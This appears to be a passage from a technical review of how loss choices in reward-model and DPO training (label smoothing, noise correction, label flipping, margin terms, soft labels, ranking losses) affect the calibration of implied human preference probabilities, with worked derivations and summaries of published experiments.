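Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a separate correction for each person. The main experiment uses PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses on a scale from 0 to 100. Some people use the whole scale, while others give nearly everything a high rating. Raj models person j's rating of a response as

rating = α_j · score + β_j + noise,

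where the score comes from a shared reward model, the slope α_j measures how strongly the person's ratings respond to it, and the offset β_j is their baseline.

A line fitted to only a few ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each person's slope and offset towards the population average. The weight on the person's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values across people and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. If τ² and V are equal, the result is halfway between the person's estimate and the average. More ratings reduce V, which increases the weight on the person's own estimate.

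For 1,394 people with at least six ratings each, the typical error (root mean squared error) on held-out ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everyone and 23.7 with a separate line for each person. Moving the separate lines towards the average reduced the error to 23.3, which is 8.6% lower than with the single line. However, the improvement depends on the reward model. In a test on a different dataset, the method increased the error for two of three Llama-family models.

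These figures are for ratings, not win probabilities. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, and that part appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. It mainly reflects that some people give higher ratings than others. When the same person compares two responses, the offset cancels, because (α_j · r(A) + β_j) − (α_j · r(B) + β_j) = α_j · (r(A) − r(B)).

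The slope affects win probabilities because it acts as a separate temperature for each person. Raj reports that the Bradley–Terry log loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, although the median change was close to zero. He attributes the improvement to a minority of people with unusual offsets. The offsets should cancel, so this explanation is puzzling unless those people also have unusual slopes.

The correction left accuracy on pairs at 68.3%, because a positive slope preserves the order of the scores and the slope was positive for all but one of the 1,394 people. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and the reward model scores A higher. For someone in the other 30%, a positive personal slope can bring the predicted probability of choosing A close to 50%, but not below it.

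## What do label smoothing and margin terms do to the probabilities?

Temperature scaling corrects the scores after training, but developers can instead change the loss so that training produces different margins. Label smoothing shrinks the margins, while noise correction and margin terms enlarge them. All three can move the implied win probabilities away from the agreement rates. Most studies report accuracy or the quality of the resulting policy, so the effect of these changes on calibration has to be worked out mainly from the mathematics.

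The table shows the implied win probability at which each loss is lowest, assuming unlimited data.

| Agreement rate | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Noise correction, ε = 0.1 | Margin term of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| 70% | 66% | 75% | 81% |
| 80% | 74% | 88% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the chosen response with 1 − ε. If the chosen response leads by a margin m, the loss is

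−(1 − ε) ln σ(m) − ε ln(1 − σ(m)).

The slope of the smoothed loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − (1 − ε), so the loss is lowest at m = ln((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, that is ln 9, or about 2.2. The ordinary log loss on a single vote keeps falling as the margin grows, but the smoothed loss rises once the margin passes 2.2, even if every annotator agrees.

If a share q of people prefer A, the average target for A is

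q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

An agreement rate of 70% therefore becomes 66%, and an otherwise calibrated model becomes underconfident. The margin shrinks by about a fifth at an agreement rate of 60%, almost a third at 90% and more than half at 99%, so no single temperature can undo the change. If training reached the ideal fit, a developer could recover the agreement rate as (p̂ − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

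A reward model can't always match the smoothed targets exactly, because its margins must add up and smoothed margins generally don't. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so that A leads C by 2. After smoothing with ε = 0.1, the targets correspond to margins of 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42. The first two add up to about 1.55, so no set of rewards can match all three targets.

Smoothing can still improve calibration if the network memorises individual votes. Suppose it memorises one vote on a pair where 70% of people prefer A. Another person agrees with that vote with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so the best target is 58% and the best ε is 0.42. With ε = 0.1, the model would give the memorised choice 90%, which is far too high but much better than the 99.9% it might give without smoothing. If the network instead learns from many similar pairs, their votes average out to 70% and the best ε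 is zero. The right amount of smoothing therefore depends on how much the network memorises as well as on how much people disagree.

Smoothing also corrects majority labels poorly, because it uses the same ε for every pair, while the ε needed depends on how much the voters agree. With five voters per pair, the ε needed is 0.23 at an agreement rate of 60%, 0.20 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%. Dividing the margins by a constant comes closer, because majority voting enlarges them all by a similar factor. Smoothing doesn't improve discrimination either, because with the same ε for clear and contested pairs, its ideal fit keeps the pairs in the same order of confidence.

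### Correcting for random votes

Smoothing adds artificial disagreement to the labels, whereas noise correction assumes they already contain too much because people sometimes vote carelessly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used noise correction in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. People compared one- or two-second video clips of the agents. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make some errors however different the clips are.

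A random answer picks the less preferred clip half of the time, so this assumption amounts to flipping 5% of votes. With a flip rate of ε, the chance of a vote for A is

ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m),

and training fits this whole expression to the votes. At the ideal fit, σ(m) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If 70% of votes go to A and ε is 0.05, σ(m) is 72% and the margin is 0.96 instead of 0.85. With ε = 0.1, σ(m) is 75% and the margin is 1.10.

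The whole expression can be calibrated to people's actual votes, and σ(m) alone to the votes they would cast if they were never careless. A developer who trains with the correction and then leaves it out when computing probabilities will get overconfident predictions of actual votes.

Noise correction is right if a known share of votes are errors unrelated to the responses. In the earlier example, where mistakes reduced a 90% preference among careful voters to 82% of the votes, noise correction with ε = 0.1 recovers the 90%, whereas smoothing would lower the 82% to 76%. Smoothing is right in the reverse case, when careful people label the training data but the developer wants to predict the votes of people who make random mistakes at rate ε.

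Noise correction overstates the preference probability if the dissenting votes reflect real tastes. At an agreement rate of 90% and ε = 0.1, it treats every dissenting vote as a labeling error, which makes the margin infinite.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues don't say how they chose 10%, and instead fits the rate of random answers to the data. This is possible because people misjudge fewer comparisons as the gap in quality grows, while carelessness flips a fixed share of choices whatever the gap. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, includes some with each pattern. If people choose the favourite only 95% of the time even at the largest margins, either a 5% flip rate or a 5% minority with the opposite taste would explain it.

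A surprising vote also has a different effect under each loss. The table shows how strongly one vote pushes up the chosen response's margin, depending on its current margin, with ε = 0.1. A negative number means training lowers the margin.

| Current margin of the chosen response | Ordinary log loss | Label smoothing | Noise correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
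| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

With noise correction, a vote against a confident prediction has almost no effect, because if the model is right, the vote is probably an error. But if the model is confidently wrong, the votes that could correct it also have little effect. Noise correction doesn't cap the margin either. At a margin of 3, an agreeing vote still pushes the scores further apart, so memorised votes can produce margins that keep growing.

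### Flipping and smoothing suspect labels

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which labels were wrong instead of assuming a single error rate. Their experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, which are now old, but compared label flipping, label smoothing and margin terms on the same data.

They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, each with the data in a different order. For every pair, they averaged the ten margins between the chosen and rejected responses and called this average the preference strength. One pair, in which the worker had chosen a refusal to give out a singer's home address, had a strength of 9.16. Another, with two nearly identical questions about someone's running plans, had a strength of 0.003. About 25% of training pairs had a negative strength,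 meaning that on average the models scored the rejected response higher.

Wang and colleagues treated most of the strongly negative pairs as labelling errors. To check this, they had GPT-4 label held-out pairs. It agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54% of those with a strength near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest.

These results don't show that the human labels were wrong, because GPT-4 and the reward models may share preferences that many workers don't have. Ordinary disagreement could also produce this many negative pairs, since by the earlier rough estimate even a perfect model would mispredict about 24% of the choices in Anthropic's data.

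The researchers then divided the training data into ten groups by strength and trained a separate reward model on each. The table summarises the effects on held-out accuracy.

| Training pairs, from lowest to highest strength | Effect of training on them alone | Effect of changing the labels or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing | Flipping the labels improved accuracy; on the lowest 10%, smoothing also reduced the damage |
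| 20–40% | About as good as guessing | In the 30–40% group, smoothing did almost nothing and a margin term helped slightly |
| Highest 10% | Useful, but the model overfitted quickly | Smoothing helped substantially, a margin term slightly, and the combination most |

On the strongest pairs, the training loss fell quickly to nearly zero while the held-out loss rose. Smoothing prevents the training loss from reaching zero; with ε = 0.1, it can't fall below 0.33. Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes the model learn more general features instead of superficial patterns. The improvement in accuracy is consistent with smoothing reducing memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities improved.

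Flipping preference labels is riskier for calibration. If 70% of people prefer A and a developer flips every vote for B, the model learns that A wins 100% of the time. Majority voting has the same effect when each comparison has several votes. With flipping, each comparison can have a single vote, and developers use reward models to determine which side is the majority.

Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they flipped the 10% of labels with the lowest strength, most implied win probabilities on both training and held-out pairs ended up near 0 or 1. This took about 5,000 training steps, roughly one pass through the data, versus about 10,000 with the unmodified labels. They see the faster convergence as evidence that the model is learning people's true intentions. But people often disagreed about these comparisons, so such extreme probabilities on most held-out pairs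 are almost certainly overconfident.

On the original held-out human labels, models trained on the unmodified labels were more accurate than models trained with flipping or smoothing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to noise, but memorising random errors in the training data can't help a model predict held-out votes. The unmodified labels must have contained regularities in the workers' choices that flipping and smoothing removed or weakened. These could be biases that a developer would rather the model didn't learn, but a model meant to predict what workers choose needs them.

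The modified labels had clearer benefits in policy training. Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy moved away steadily with the three reward models trained with suspect labels flipped or smoothed, but rapidly and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model and with one that had only a margin term. GPT-4 judged that all four modified reward models led to clearly better answers to harmful prompts than the ordinary one did, and to somewhat better answers to ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues smoothed labels only for pairs with a negative strength, so these results aren't evidence for smoothing every label.

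### A different error rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the fixed ε with one that depends on the pair. A logistic regression predicts the chance that a label is flipped from the responses' lengths, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the current margin between them. With p as the model's probability for the labelled winner and ε as the predicted flip rate, the loss is

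−ln((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)).

If ε is 0.5, the label has no influence on the margin, and if ε is above 0.5, training moves the margin in the opposite direction to the label. The researchers prove that with unlimited data and the correct flip rates, minimising this loss gives the same solution as training on clean labels.

The regression has to estimate the flip rates from the same votes as the preferences. A response with 66% of the votes could be one that 70% of people prefer with a flip rate of 10%, or one that 90% prefer with a flip rate of 30%. The regression can separate these cases only by assuming which features cause errors. Length is a doubtful choice of feature because it was the most common reason that annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 disagreed, often legitimately. A model could mistake a preference for short answers for an error and become overconfident about long ones.

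Xu and colleagues tested their loss with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and uses the change in a response's log probability as the response's score. Their main dataset was UltraFeedback, in which language models had rated the responses. They flipped labels according to a simulated error model and measured accuracy on clean labels. These are the results in percent for a 1-billion-parameter model.

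| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Flip rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 67.2 | 73.1 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 69.8 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 70.8 |

Smoothing barely helped, probably because the simulated errors were systematic. Labels flipped only if the pair's features made an error very likely, so the errors could dominate whole groups of similar pairs, and a fixed ε can't reverse them. Estimating a flip rate for each pair worked much better, even though, in the tests with added flips, the regression used only the responses' lengths and the simulated errors came from a logistic model of all the features. But the experiment assumed that predictable departures from the original labels are errors.

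Without added flips, the method improved accuracy by 4.8 points, but its win rate against the starting model, as judged by another language model, was 66.9%, about the same as ordinary DPO's 67.0%. The study didn't measure calibration, and UltraFeedback's ratings don't come from people, so it can't show whether the method recovers human agreement rates.

### Fixed margin terms

A margin term c makes the loss on one vote

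−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − c).

With a margin term c, the loss keeps falling as the chosen response's lead grows past c, because the logistic function has no threshold that would make c a minimum requirement. If the model memorises a vote, the lead therefore keeps growing, just as it does without the term.

On a contested pair, the term increases the influence of both sides, and the majority gains more. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and c is 1. At the calibrated margin of 0.85, the votes for A push the margin up with a total weight of 0.7 · σ(1 − 0.85) = 0.38, and the votes for B push it down with a weight of 0.3 · σ(1 + 0.85) = 0.26. The margin therefore keeps growing until the two are equal:

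q · σ(c − m) = (1 − q) · σ(c + m).

With a margin term of 1 and an agreement rate of 70%, the expected loss is lowest at a reward margin of m = 1.43, which implies a win probability of 81%. The same term makes the reward margin 1.8 times its correct value at an agreement rate of 60% and 1.4 times at 90%. Majority voting with three people causes a similar distortion. Dividing the reward margins by about 1.6 would remove most of the distortion from the margin term.

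A fixed margin term mostly rescales the margins, so it shouldn't change accuracy much. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, using DPO on UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 71.15% without a margin term and 71.18% with a term of 1.

### Margin terms from ratings

Developers usually vary the margin term with the strength of the preference. For the reward models behind its Llama 2 chat models, Meta had annotators rate the response they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, and used larger margin terms for stronger ratings. According to *Llama 2* (2023), this improved the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, especially on pairs with clearly different responses. It also pushed the scores into two groups, high and low, as one would expect from a loss that enlarges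 margins.

On Meta's helpfulness test set, the final helpfulness model was 80.7% accurate for pairs rated "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for the weakest rating. An implied win probability close to 100% would therefore be overconfident even for a typical pair in the top category. The published results don't compare these accuracies with the model's probabilities.

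When margin terms are based on ratings of preference strength, the fitted probability depends on how strongly each side feels as well as on the agreement rate. Suppose a strong preference has a margin term of 1 and a weak one has a term of 0. If 70% of people strongly prefer A and 30% weakly prefer B, the fitted probability for A is 83%. If the 70% prefer A weakly and the 30% prefer B strongly, it is 64%.

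This may be an advantage for training a policy, since a developer might reasonably give more weight to people who care more, and an agreement rate doesn't measure how much people care. But the result no longer predicts how many people will choose A, and rescaling it with a fixed temperature can't restore that prediction.

*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, used a similar margin term. Meta later dropped the term because, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains, the improvement diminished as the training data grew. If the term no longer improves accuracy, there is little reason to accept the distorted probabilities.

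### Adaptive margins

Asking annotators to rate the strength of each preference is expensive, so several methods estimate it automatically. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin term during training based on the reward model's confidence, and reports better accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the average margin from their ten reward models.

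Using a model's own margins as the margin term can exaggerate its confidence. Suppose the ten models are calibrated and give A an average margin of 0.85, which matches A's 70% share of the votes. The term is the chosen response's lead in the ensemble, so it is 0.85 for votes for A and −0.85 for votes for B. The loss is lowest when σ(m − 0.85) = 0.70, where m is the new margin. This gives m = 1.69 and raises A's implied win probability from 70% to 84%. In general, a term of this kind doubles every correct margin.

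Chittepu and colleagues instead ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger, for example whether A beats B more clearly than C beats D. They then use the margin of the weaker preference as the margin term for the stronger one. In their first version, the margins grew without limit and training became unstable, so they capped the margin term.

They simulated the annotators' answers from UltraFeedback's scores and chose which preferences to compare in two ways. In one, every preference was the stronger of the two equally often. In the other, they paired preferences at random, so strong preferences were the stronger of the two more often. The table includes how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those of ordinary DPO, and the correlation between the trained model's margins and the differences in UltraFeedback's scores.

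| Margin term | Accuracy | Correlation with score differences | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| Fixed at 1 | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| Difference in UltraFeedback scores | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Compared preferences, equal representation | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random pairing | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

Equal representation improved accuracy by almost 9 points, mainly on pairs with small score differences, but made the margins a worse guide to the size of those differences. Random pairing had the opposite effect and also produced the best answers. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1-mini as the annotator, random pairing again had the highest win rate (62.2%), but its accuracy (63.0%) was about the same as ordinary DPO's (62.8%).

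Like the Pearson Distance Correlation, the correlation in the table doesn't change if all the margins double, so a high value doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated. The main results don't include a measure of calibration.

The largest gains in accuracy come from a specialised task. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to judge how well a chatbot plays a fictional character. Their margin term measures how much more likely the model itself is to write the chosen response than the rejected one. They report a 13-point improvement over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but only part of it comes from the margin term.

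| Training method | Accuracy on knowledge of the character | Accuracy on the character's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| With the margin term | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Also trained to write the chosen responses | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Also trained on automatically labelled pairs | 69.4% | 68.2% |

Fang and colleagues don't report calibration in their main results either. Their loss still suggests a way to recover the probabilities, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the term, as in Wang and colleagues' method. If the loss reaches its minimum, the calibrated probability is σ(m − c), where m is the reward model's margin for one response over the other and c is the term with the responses in the same order. Both m and c are available for new pairs, so a developer could compute this probability without retraining the model. Using σ(m) alone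 would treat the term as evidence from the votes.

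## Does training on the split of annotators' votes help?

Label smoothing uses the same target for every pair, however much people disagree about it. If several annotators have judged each pair, a developer can use their vote share as the target, such as 75% for a 3-to-1 split and 100% for a unanimous vote. These targets, called soft labels, avoid the overconfidence that majority labels cause, but they lead to the same ideal fit as training on each vote separately. Reward models trained this way still don't give contested pairs smaller margins than ones annotators agree on.

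### The soft-label loss

If k of n annotators prefer A to B and A leads by a margin m, the soft-label loss is

−(k/n) ln σ(m) − (1 − k/n) ln(1 − σ(m)),

and its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − k/n. Now suppose the developer treats every vote as a separate training example. Each of the k votes for A contributes a slope of σ(m) − 1, and each of the n − k votes for B contributes σ(m). The total is

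k(σ(m) − 1) + (n − k)σ(m) = n(σ(m) − k/n).

This is the soft-label slope multiplied by n. If every pair has the same number of votes, the factor n only rescales the loss. Otherwise, pairs with more votes have more influence, so a HelpSteer2 pair with five annotators counts 1.7 times as much as one with three. Weighting each vote by 1/n removes this difference.

*Diverging Preferences* trained models on every annotator's label, which is a direct test of soft labels apart from the weighting and the handling of ties. These models were less overconfident than those trained on majority labels, but no better at identifying contested pairs.

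Soft labels also limit the damage when a network memorises its training data. With a 3-to-1 split, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas with a majority label it keeps falling as the margin grows. It also keeps falling with a soft label if the vote is unanimous. If 70% of people prefer A, four annotators will all agree about a quarter of the time, so soft labels based on few votes stop only some margins from growing without limit.

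### Why contested pairs still don't stand out

The soft-label loss is linear in the vote share, so if a network gives every pair in a group the same margin, the best margin depends only on the group's average share. Suppose that in one group, 70% of annotators prefer the longer response in every pair. In another, all annotators prefer the longer response in 70% of the pairs and the shorter one in the rest. The votes differ between the groups, but the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85 in both. To give agreed pairs larger margins than contested ones, the network has to predict from the text both which pairs annotators agree on and which response they prefer in those pairs.

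The models in *Diverging Preferences* didn't manage this, possibly because they had too few training pairs, because the disagreement is unpredictable from the text, or because a single score per response is too restrictive.

Unpredictability can't be the whole explanation, because a model with a second output for the variance identified contested pairs better than chance on the same data. Researchers could test whether more data would help by training the same reward model on a quarter, half and all of the pairs and checking whether its AUROC for contested pairs keeps rising. They could test whether the single score is the problem by training a classifier that reads both responses together and outputs one probability, so that its log-odds need not be a difference between two scores. If the classifier identified contested pairs and the reward model didn't, the single score would be the cause.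 If both failed, the cause would more likely be that one probability can't separate annotators' disagreement from the model's own uncertainty.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, had more success with ordinary classification. They trained small classifiers on top of fixed pretrained networks, using either vote shares or majority labels. The tasks were natural language inference with 100 votes per item, politeness ratings with about 7, and ambiguous photographs with about 50. Training on vote shares gave a lower Kullback–Leibler divergence between the vote shares and the predictions than training on majority labels, by 13%, 16% and 32%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference task and stayed about the same on the other two.

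The classifiers also became more uncertain on the items people disagreed about. Singh and colleagues measured this by correlating the entropy of the votes with the entropy of the predictions, where entropy is highest when all options are equally likely. The correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on the inference task and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs.

These datasets have only 1,100 to 3,700 items each, so a classifier can learn something about disagreement from a small dataset. But the comparison doesn't show which feature of reward modelling causes the difficulty, because the classifiers had a separate output for each class and, on two of the tasks, far more votes per item. The improvement is also modest, since a correlation of 0.28 means the classifier's uncertainty accounts for about 8% of the variation in disagreement, even with 100 votes per item.

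### Whose preferences does a soft label describe?

Vote shares are only one source of soft labels. Developers with one annotator per pair can ask how strong the preference is, record how long the decision took, or get a probability from a language model, though these numbers measure different things.

| Source | What the number measures | Whose preferences it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Several annotators | Share who chose A | The population the annotators came from |
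| Stated strength | How much better one annotator considers the chosen response | That annotator |
| Response time | How quickly one annotator decided | That annotator |
| AI judge's probability | How likely the judge is to name A | No human population |
| AI judge with assigned personas | Share of simulated raters who chose A | The mix of personas the developer specified |

Of these, only votes from several people give a direct estimate of an agreement rate. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, describes a method that trains on such vote shares.

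Converting the stated strength of annotators' preferences to a probability can badly distort the agreement rate. Suppose 80% of annotators slightly prefer A and 20% slightly prefer B. If a developer sets the target for a response to 75% whenever an annotator calls it slightly better, the average target for A is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%. The model becomes underconfident because the conversion treats each annotator's mild preference as disagreement among annotators.

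Response time has a similar problem. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, but a slow choice may also reflect a long response or a slow reader. Converting response time into a probability requires an assumption about how decision times relate to preferences, and the result would at best measure the strength of one person's preference.

An AI judge's probability can be far from the human agreement rate. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) asked PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, which of two responses was better, and converted its probabilities for the two answers into a soft label, averaged over both orders of the responses. On popular datasets, including Anthropic's, most of these labels were between 95% and 100%. But Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, so the judge was probably much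 more certain than people would be. A reward model trained on its labels would learn the same overconfidence.

### Asking annotators to estimate the agreement rate

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get soft labels from a single annotator. The developer would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. The annotator then estimates how other people would choose, and if they pick "slightly better", the developer uses 75% as the target.

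The method assumes that the labels for a pair average out to its agreement rate. For a pair with an 80% agreement rate and three possible labels, the assumption holds if 60% of annotators say "better" and 40% say "the same", since 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. Under this assumption, any set of labels leads to the same average loss with unlimited data. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels have a statistical advantage when data is limited, because they reduce the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

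The test used simulated labels for about 80,000 pairs. A 27-billion-parameter reward model provided a probability for each pair, and labels with two, three or five levels were drawn at random so that their average matched that probability. Reward models based on Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) were then trained on these labels. The table shows their log loss against the exact probabilities on held-out pairs.

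| Training labels | Log loss, Llama | RewardBench accuracy, Llama | Log loss, Gemma | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated vote | 0.574 | 76.7% | 0.571 | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 0.572 | 80.2% | 0.570 | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 0.571 | 81.0% | 0.570 | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 0.571 | 81.9% | 0.570 | 87.0% |

Training on the finer labels improved accuracy by about 5 points on RewardBench, whose pairs differ from the training data. But the log loss on held-out pairs hardly changed, and the differences were about as large as the variation between training runs. A model trained on one vote per pair learned the probabilities nearly as well as one trained on the exact values.

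The comparison favours the finer labels in two ways. An exact probability gives as much information as an unlimited number of votes, so the labels in the table would not cost the same if they came from people. The simulation also guarantees unbiased labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether annotators can judge, for example, that 75% of people would agree with them. If annotators tend to assume that others share their tastes, their labels would be too extreme.

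A second experiment used only two or three label levels and varied the share of ties, which had a target of 50%, among 32,768 training pairs. Without ties, the log loss against the larger model's probabilities was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, both worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed for Llama and rose by less than 2 points for Gemma. Discarding ties can therefore make the probabilities much worse with little effect on the ranking.

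### Soft labels in direct preference optimization

Conservative DPO uses the soft-label loss, which stops increasing the margin once the implied win probability reaches the label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* compares this with the loss −ln σ((2p − 1)m), where m is the margin and p is the soft label for the preferred response. Under the second loss, pairs with p = 50% have no effect and pairs near 50% have little.

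The alternative isn't calibrated. With p = 70%, its loss is −ln σ(0.4m), which keeps falling as the margin m grows. A contested pair pushes the margin up more slowly than an agreed one, but the loss has no minimum at m ≈ 0.85, where σ(m) would match the 70% vote.

The experiments used PaLM 2-XS as the policy. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L, which had also provided the training labels, preferred the policy's responses to those of a reference model. Plasma Plan is a dataset of everyday plans, such as how to see a film, and many of its soft labels are moderate.

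| Loss | Plasma Plan, against PaLM 2-L | Plasma Plan, against GPT-4 | Anthropic helpfulness, against PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 83.2% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Soft-label loss | 76.0% | 35.7% | 83.3% |
| Geometric averaging | 85.5% | 72.4% | 88.9% |

The soft-label loss produced the worst responses of the three, although it was the best on average at predicting which of two responses the judge preferred. Ordinary DPO was 94% accurate on pairs like its training data but only 62% on pairs that included a GPT-4 response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes the conflict between prediction accuracy and response quality to the policy always picking the most likely next word, since fitting the preferences accurately can leave a mediocre response as the most likely one. This is evidence that a good model of preferences doesn't guarantee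 a good policy under DPO. It is weak evidence about human agreement, because the same language model produced the labels and the final judgements.

### Ranking pairs by strength of preference

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of preference strengths, for example that annotators agreed more on one pair than on another, so it doesn't have to convert strength into a probability. The developer sorts a group of pairs from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 at the end. Each pair's score is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, and the reward model learns scores that make this order likely under the Plackett–Luce model.

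With a single pair, the probability that it ranks above the dummy item is e^m/(e^m + 1) = σ(m), so the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With two or more pairs, training also pushes the margins of stronger preferences above those of weaker ones. When it uses response times, the method compares only pairs that the same annotator judged, because some people are slower than others.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three measures of strength on MultiPref and averaged the results over 30 training runs:

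- Agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and matched that model's accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.
- Stated strength, which was either slight or clear, raised accuracy by 0.6 points, well within the range of chance (p = 0.41).
- Response time performed poorly, possibly because the recorded times included writing justifications and answering other questions about each pair.

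The results support using agreement to improve a reward model's accuracy. However, the language experiments didn't measure calibration, and the ranking loss doesn't generally preserve it. Suppose the network treats all pairs alike, 70% of people prefer the same kind of response, and the developer ranks pairs two at a time in random order. The loss is then lowest at an implied win probability of 63% rather than 70%. This shrinkage may explain why random rankings also improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs, though not on RewardBench 2. An informative order changes the margins in other ways, so a developer who wants probabilities from ResponseRank would have to rescale the margins afterwards and check the resulting probabilities against individual votes.

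### Many pairs or many votes?

The 30% saving in pairs may not reduce the amount of annotation, because measuring agreement on MultiPref took four votes per pair. The same budget would have paid for one vote on each of four times as many pairs.

For learning average agreement rates, it is usually better to collect single votes on many pairs than several votes on fewer pairs. Suppose a developer can collect 10,000 votes for one kind of pair. Half of the pairs have an agreement rate of 50% and half have a rate of 90%, but the network can't distinguish them, so it has to learn the average of 70%. With one vote on each of 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.46 percentage points. With ten votes on each of 1,000 pairs, it is 0.75 points, and 2.7 times as many votes would be needed to match the precision of single votes. Additional votes on a pair reduce the noise from the choice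 of annotators, but not the noise from the choice of pairs. More pairs also expose the network to a wider range of prompts.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two strategies for language models that act as judges. Their judges read both responses together and write down the probability that one is better. They trained judges on 50,000 votes, spread over either 5,000 pairs with ten votes each or 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair as a randomly chosen persona, such as a safety advocate or an everyday user.

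The training method differed too. With ten votes per pair, the judges learned to write the vote share by supervised fine-tuning. With one vote per pair, they learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the Brier score of their probability. The table gives the judges' ECE and the average squared gap between their probabilities and the ten-vote shares on 1,000 test pairs.

| Method | Squared gap, Gemma 2 9B | ECE, Gemma 2 9B | Squared gap, Qwen 2.5 7B | ECE, Qwen 2.5 7B |
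|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| No training, with reasoning first | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| 5,000 pairs, ten votes each | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| 50,000 pairs, one vote each | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

The judges trained on single votes had the smallest squared gaps. They also agreed with the majority more often, on 87% and 86% of the test pairs, compared with 83% for both judges trained on ten votes per pair.

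The headline ECE reductions of 4% to 45% are less impressive than they look, because they are relative to untrained judges that state a probability without reasoning first. On Gemma, temperature scaling and the untrained judge that reasoned first both had a lower ECE than any of the trained judges. ECE is also the less relevant measure here, because Li and colleagues computed it against the majority's choice, which makes a judge that predicts vote shares accurately look underconfident.

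The main comparison can't show whether the larger number of pairs caused the improvement, because the training methods also differed. A follow-up experiment on Qwen used reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. This worked better than no training but worse than reinforcement learning on the 50,000 single votes. That supports using more pairs, although the larger dataset probably also meant more training steps.

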